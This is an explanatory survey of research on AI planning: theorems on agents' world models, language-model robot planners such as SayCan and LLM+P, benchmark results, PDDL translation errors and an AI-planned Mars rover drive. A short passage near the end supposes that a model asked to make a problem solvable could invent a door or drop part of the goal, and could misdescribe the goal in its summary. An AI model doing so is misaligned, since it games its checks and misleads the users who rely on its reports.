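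*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), an earlier paper by Richens and Tom Everitt, proves that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Such agents are much like those that Kenton and colleagues had defined. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to such changes requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment.

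### Extensions in 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. With a larger δ, an agent could toss a coin to choose between the red and green buttons every time and reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough. The experimenter can ask the robot to choose between having the door open on all of the next *r* pushes and having it stay shut on the next one. If the door opens 70% of the time, the best robot chooses three openings over one failure, because three openings have a probability of 0.34 and one failure has a probability of 0.30. It chooses one failure over four openings, which have a probability of 0.24. These two choices already place the door's true probability of opening between 0.68 and 0.72.

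The theorem also holds for agents that see only part of the state, or none of it, because the goals refer to the true state and an agent may achieve one without noticing. After its first choice, the agent can succeed by acting at random until the required events have happened, however long that takes. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and may fail if the agent is penalised for slowness. Both conditions are common in robotics, since a robot usually has to recognise when it has finished and cannot keep trying indefinitely.

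Real agents are also better at some goals than others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) requires competence only at goals that involve a particular transition, rather than at every goal, and guarantees an accurate estimate only for that transition. If a robot is good at tasks with doors, an experimenter can learn from it how doors behave, but not necessarily how lifts do.

Researchers still use "world model" for quite different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists programs that generate video, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. Evidence that a robot has one kind does not show that it has another.

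### A strange goal or a false belief

Each of these methods assumes something that an engineer may not know. Planning derives behaviour from a goal and an action model. Ramírez and Geffner derive the goal from behaviour and an action model, and Richens and colleagues derive the model from behaviour and known goals. If both the goal and the robot's model are unknown, the same behaviour can have several explanations. If a robot keeps driving up to a closed door, its goal may be to reach the door, or its goal may be to reach the next room and its model may represent the door as open.

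Richens and colleagues describe a variant that helps with such cases. It assumes that the agent's choices are nearly the best according to its own model, and it recovers that model, including any errors. An experimenter could use it to discover that the robot expects to get through the closed door, but only if the robot is pursuing the goals the experimenter gives it.

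## Language models as robot planners, 2022–2026

Someone using a classical planner has to state the goal in a notation like PDDL and describe every relevant fact about the starting state. *Large language models*, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, seemed likely to make both jobs easier. They accept requests in ordinary language and have learned everyday knowledge that nobody had to enter as facts, such as that a sponge helps with a spilled drink. From 2022, researchers tried using them both to translate ordinary language into planner notation and to generate plans directly.

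### Steps weighted by what the robot can do

A language model that has only processed text has no information about what a particular robot can do or what is in front of it. Someone who asks it for help with a spill may get the advice to use a vacuum cleaner, though the robot has none. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this problem in SayCan, a system for a one-armed kitchen robot at Google. The robot had a list of *skills*, short learned behaviours with labels such as "pick up the sponge". SayCan chose among them in a loop:

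1. The language model gives each label a probability of being the right next step for the request.
2. A second network uses the camera picture to estimate the robot's chance of succeeding at each skill from where it is.
3. The program multiplies the two numbers, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product.
4. The program adds that skill's label to the text and starts again, until the best next step is "done".

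For the spilled drink, the robot found a sponge, picked it up and brought it to the user.

Multiplying by the chance of success steers the robot away from steps it cannot do, but not from steps it will regret. Suppose the robot is in front of the closed door, with the box beside it and no way to put the box down again. The numbers might be:

| Skill | Language model's probability | Chance of success now | Product |
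|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the box | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Open the door | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Carry the box to B | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The robot picks up the box and gets stuck. A better language model might rank opening the door first, but SayCan does not check whether the remaining steps will still be possible after each action.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 requests in a replica of an office kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, and then in the real kitchen. An attempt counted as a success if at least two of three judges agreed that it was. In the replica, SayCan chose suitable steps for 84% of the requests and the robot completed 74%. In the real kitchen, SayCan chose suitable steps for 81% and the robot completed 60%. Without the estimates of each skill's chance of success, the share of suitable plans in the replica fell to 67%.

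SayCan did worse on long requests, planning 73% of them correctly while the robot completed 47%, mostly because the language model stopped too early, for example after the robot had brought one of two objects. When the researchers added skills for drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

SayCan's main strength is interpreting loosely worded requests. When a user who had just exercised asked for a drink and a snack to recover, the robot brought water and an apple. But SayCan is not a sound planner, because nothing checks that its steps lead to the goal. It also has no written action model, and relies on success estimates in place of preconditions and the language model's general knowledge in place of effects. If the sponge slips from the gripper, the language model's prompt still lists "pick up the sponge" as done, and only the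 next round of success estimates can reveal the problem.

### Controllers without a plan

Each of SayCan's skills came from a network that takes a camera picture and a short command and outputs movements of the arm, gripper and wheels. Ahn and colleagues also gave such a network the users' full requests, with no language model to divide them into steps. It completed none of the 101 tasks, failing even on requests that needed only one skill, because the wording was unfamiliar. When a program first replaced each request with the most similar known command, the robot completed 9 of the 15 single-skill requests and none of the others.

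That network had been trained only on short commands, so its failure is weak evidence about controllers trained on longer tasks. Later *vision-language-action models*, such as Google DeepMind's RT-2 from 2023, start from a model trained on text and pictures from the web and then learn to output movements as well. Like the reactive robots of the 1980s, they respond to what they sense at each moment instead of following a stored sequence of steps.

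But such a controller produces no plan for a validator to check and no formula that states its goal. The main evidence of its reliability is therefore its success rate in trials, and a high rate in one kitchen may not carry over to another. SayCan at least produced a list of steps that a person could read before the robot moved.

### Why researchers thought language models could not plan

A language model can write a plausible plan without ensuring that every step is possible. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) therefore used a plan validator to check models' answers instead of judging whether they looked sensible. Models received written rules for stacking blocks, one solved example and a new puzzle. GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 puzzles, though none had more than five blocks. A planner must also keep track of the state to avoid proposing impossible steps, but when GPT-4 was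 given a valid sequence of actions and asked for the resulting state, it was right only 191 times out of 600.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues tested language models on block-stacking puzzles and on versions with scrambled names, in which random strings or misleading words replaced terms such as "block" and "pick up". The rules stayed the same, so the change made no difference to a classical planner. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) reports that Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of the 600 ordinary puzzles but none of the scrambled ones. They concluded that the models were mostly recalling similar plans from their training text, not working out new ones.

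Their theoretical argument was that a language model spends a fixed amount of computation on each word, however hard the problem, while the time needed for planning has no fixed limit. They considered the objection that a model can write out intermediate steps before answering, but asking for these steps helped little in their experiments. The same group found that GPT-4 was also poor at checking answers. When it criticised its own solutions to map-colouring problems, the results got worse because it rejected correct solutions and ended with wrong ones.

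The experiments were strong evidence about the models of the time. The argument about computation was weaker as a prediction, because developers soon trained models to write much longer and more useful reasoning before answering.

### Translation for a classical planner

A model that is good with language but bad at search can translate the request and leave the search to a planner. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) divides the work this way. An expert writes the action model once for each type of task. GPT-4 receives a description of a particular problem, plus one example description with its PDDL version, and writes a PDDL file listing the objects, starting facts and goal. The classical planner Fast Downward then searches for a plan. GPT-4 can put the plan into words for a person, or the system can send the actions to a robot.

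Liu and colleagues compared this with asking GPT-4 for the plan directly, using 20 problems of each of seven types. The table counts every correct plan, whether or not it was the shortest:

| Type of problem | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 and a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Stacking blocks | 30% | 90% |
| Painting floor tiles | 0% | 0% |
| Moving objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
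| Storing crates | 25% | 85% |
| Building towers to climb | 0% | 20% |
| Changing tyres | 15% | 90% |

GPT-4 solved 24 of 140 problems alone and 97 with the planner. Most of the remaining failures came from faulty translations. In the tile problems, for instance, GPT-4 left out which tiles were next to each other, so the robots in the planner's model could not move. Without the example translation, GPT-4 produced no usable file.

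Liu and colleagues also tried the system on a home robot that had to put a mustard bottle in the pantry and throw away a soup can. The planner had the robot carry the bottle to the table where the can was, put it down, throw the can away, and then take the bottle to the pantry. When GPT-4 was asked for a plan directly, it sent the robot to the pantry first and then back for the can. Its plan cost was 31, compared with 22 for the planner's.

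In this design, the planner ensures that plans are sound and an expert supplies the action model, so the language model can no longer cause errors in either. It can still describe the problem incorrectly. If it leaves out a fact, the error is often noticed because the planner finds no plan, but a missing part of the goal may go unnoticed. Suppose the owner of the cold store asks for the box to be inside with the door shut, and the translation omits the door. The planner then returns a plan that is correct for the translated goal but leaves the door open. A validator would also accept the plan, because it checks against the same file.

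### Proposals and a validator

Kambhampati and colleagues thought that translation made too little use of the knowledge in language models. In their LLM-Modulo design, a language model proposes a plan and other programs check it for errors. For the box and the door, the model might propose "pick up the box, open the door, carry the box through". A validator then reports that opening the door requires an empty gripper, and the model uses this information to propose another plan. The loop ends when a plan passes every correctness check or the attempts run out.

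With up to 15 rounds of corrections, this method solved 82% of the block puzzles and 70% of a set of delivery problems. It solved only about 10% of the scrambled block puzzles, because the validator can reject bad plans but cannot supply a good one when the language model fails to generate it. The system is therefore sound relative to the action model, but not complete.

Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a classical planner needs far less computation for problems it can handle. Their method is meant for problems that no single planner's notation can express. They tested it on travel requests with budgets and varied sights, using a separate program to check each kind of requirement. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best earlier methods satisfied 0.7% of the requests. The checks raised this about sixfold, but the great majority still failed.

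They also let language models judge matters of taste, such as whether a robot's behaviour would seem odd to the people around it, but not whether a plan is correct. Language models may also help write the action model, but an expert must correct it, because if one model writes both the plan and the description used to check it, the same mistake can appear in both. For example, a model that has no information about doors with springs would propose carrying the box through and also write an action model in which open doors stay open.

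### The newer tests

Models trained to reason at length did better, though at first not well enough for robots. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine models 93 problems of five types. The two best, OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, each solved 63.4%, while Fast Downward failed on only two problems. On average, the rules allowed only 73% of the actions in o1's plans and 51% of those in Claude's. A robot that started on such a plan without checking it could therefore get stuck halfway.

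The change since then has been large. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models and three classical planners on 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. Some were far bigger than the earlier puzzles, with up to 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files and had one attempt without tools, and a validator checked its answer. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem.

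Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234, and LAMA, the 2008 competition winner, solved 204. OpenAI's models improved quickly, from GPT-3.5, which solved none of the problems, to GPT-4.1, which solved 20, and GPT-5, which solved 205.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
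| Making sandwiches for children with allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Painting floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Running a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Coordinating planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Pushing boxes (Sokoban) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Delivering packages | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

A difference of 11 problems is not much when each model had only one attempt. Gemini solved four more delivery problems with scrambled names than with ordinary ones, probably by chance. The differences between domains matter more. Gemini did best where plans repeat a pattern, as in the sandwich and spanner problems. The spanner problems are also hard for planners that ignore deletions when they estimate distances, such as LAMA, which solved only 15 of them, because each spanner works only once.

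The classical planners clearly outperformed Gemini in the lift, rover and Sokoban domains. In Sokoban, boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so one push into a corner can make the goal unreachable. Classical planners can try a push in their model and abandon it without the robot having to move. Choosing the best of the three classical planners and Gemini for each domain, with hindsight, would have solved 282 problems, which is a good reason to keep both kinds of planner.

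The results with scrambled names undermine the earlier claim that language models only recall plans. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure, such as Sokoban from objects being pushed on a grid, so memory may have helped there. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total with scrambled names. Other models depended more on names. GPT-5, for example, solved 205 problems with the original names and 152 with scrambled ones.

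The language models used far more computing power than the classical planners, which ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically took seconds. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models tested, needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. The operator of a delivery robot that plans hundreds of times a day would have little reason to pay for this if the robot's tasks are already written in PDDL.

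Language models also offer no guarantees. Gemini produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems. A validator restores soundness, but nothing ensures that the model will find a plan when one exists, or that the plan will be short. If a model answers that no plan exists, it gives no proof that can be checked. In Goebel and Zips's test, o1 sometimes gave this answer instead of a plan.

### Scores depend on the test

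Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, tested newer models and got a less flattering picture. They compared models that wrote plans directly with a system in which a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, wrote the problem file and Fast Downward found the plan:

| System | Deliveries | Air travel | Scrambled block puzzles |
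|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% | 34% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 64% | 6% |
| Claude 4.6 | 56% | 98% | 61% |
| GLM-5 | 23% | 76% | 82% |
| Small model and planner | 78% | 99% | 87% |

The block puzzles came from PlanBench, so they were much smaller than most of those in Corrêa and colleagues' test. Yet GPT-5.2 solved only 6% of them, while the older GPT-5 had solved 12 of the 45 larger scrambled ones (27%). Differences in the instructions or in the amount of reasoning allowed may explain the gap, but it is too wide to treat either score as a fixed measure of a model's ability.

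The comparison between the large models and the small one is more useful to a robot builder. The small model had extra training in translating problems into a planner's notation, including delivery and air-travel problems, which gave it an advantage on those. It had no such training on the PlanBench puzzles, yet it still outperformed the large models on them. When a problem fits the notation, good translation can make up for a large gap in planning ability.

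### How reliable the translations are

Translation is then the step that most needs testing, so Jiang and colleagues built NL-PDDL-Bench, a collection of about 460,000 problems in 13 domains, each with a description in words and a correct PDDL file. The language model is given the action model and has to write the objects, the starting facts and the goal. If the validator or planner detects an error in its file, the language model receives a report and has up to five chances to fix it.

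The table gives the share of readable files for which the planner found a plan:

| Model | Before extra training | After training | After training, with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 10% | 80% | 81% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 25% | 77% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 32% | 55% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 38% | 30% | 38% |

Before training, Llama wrote valid PDDL files for 76% of the problems, but few of these files described a solvable problem. Correct grammar is therefore a poor sign of a correct translation. Training greatly improved three of the four models and made the fourth worse, while repairs usually added only a few points. All four models are small, so the largest language models might do much better.

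Even a solvable file can be wrong. Jiang and colleagues also compared the facts in each file with those in the correct one. For Llama with training and repairs, on average 83% of the facts that appeared in either file appeared in both. Some differences may be harmless, but a single wrong fact can send a parcel to the wrong room.

These repairs can also introduce errors. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the planner finds no route because a delivery file lacks a road between two places, and the model fixes this by adding the road. This was the right repair because every problem in the test had a solution. In a real building, there might be no way through, and a model instructed to make the problem solvable could invent a door or drop part of the goal. The planner would accept either change, and the robot would detect that the door was missing only when it got there.

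The test also used descriptions that a program had generated from the correct files and that spelled out every fact. People leave facts out, such as that the door of the cold store is closed. A language model may well guess the missing fact, which is an advantage over any fixed translation program, but somebody has to check the guess. The user could read a summary of the goal in plain words before the robot starts. If the same model writes that summary, it may describe what the user asked for instead of what the formula requires.

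### Planning for space missions

Many practical problems are too irregular for PDDL, but a language model can write its own planning program for them. *AstroAgentBench* (2026) tests this on seven families of space-mission tasks, using a program to check whether each submitted plan is feasible and score its value to the mission. On several families, the best language-model agents scored close to or above specialised solvers. Weaker agents often produced no valid plan of any value, and even strong ones did worse on tasks that depended heavily on geometry or design.

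The successful agents wrote search programs for the particular case and compared their own calculations with the checker's reports. They also kept the best plan that had passed so far, so they did not lose it when a later experiment failed. The checker was useful during the search as well as at the end, because without it an agent could not have noticed that its physics was wrong.

Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a similar arrangement for a real rover. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that on 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove on Mars along routes planned by the company's language model, Claude. The two drives covered 456 metres, according to Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days*.

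Perseverance's human drivers normally study the terrain and set *waypoints*, places where the rover takes up new instructions, at most about 100 metres apart (*NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*). For these drives, Claude set the waypoints using the same images and data as the human planners, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*. It worked from orbital images and elevation maps, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language.

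Before sending anything to Mars, the engineers ran each route through a detailed simulation of the rover, which checked more than 500,000 variables, according to R&D World. The simulation served the same purpose as the validator in Kambhampati and colleagues' design, but it could also test physical factors that a PDDL file leaves out. It still relied on the terrain data, so it could not have revealed a hazard missing from that data.

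Two drives are too few to show how often such routes would fail, and their success reflects the checks as well as Claude's planning. The engineers estimate that the method could halve route-planning time, but the saving in regular use will depend on how long people need to check routes they did not draw themselves.
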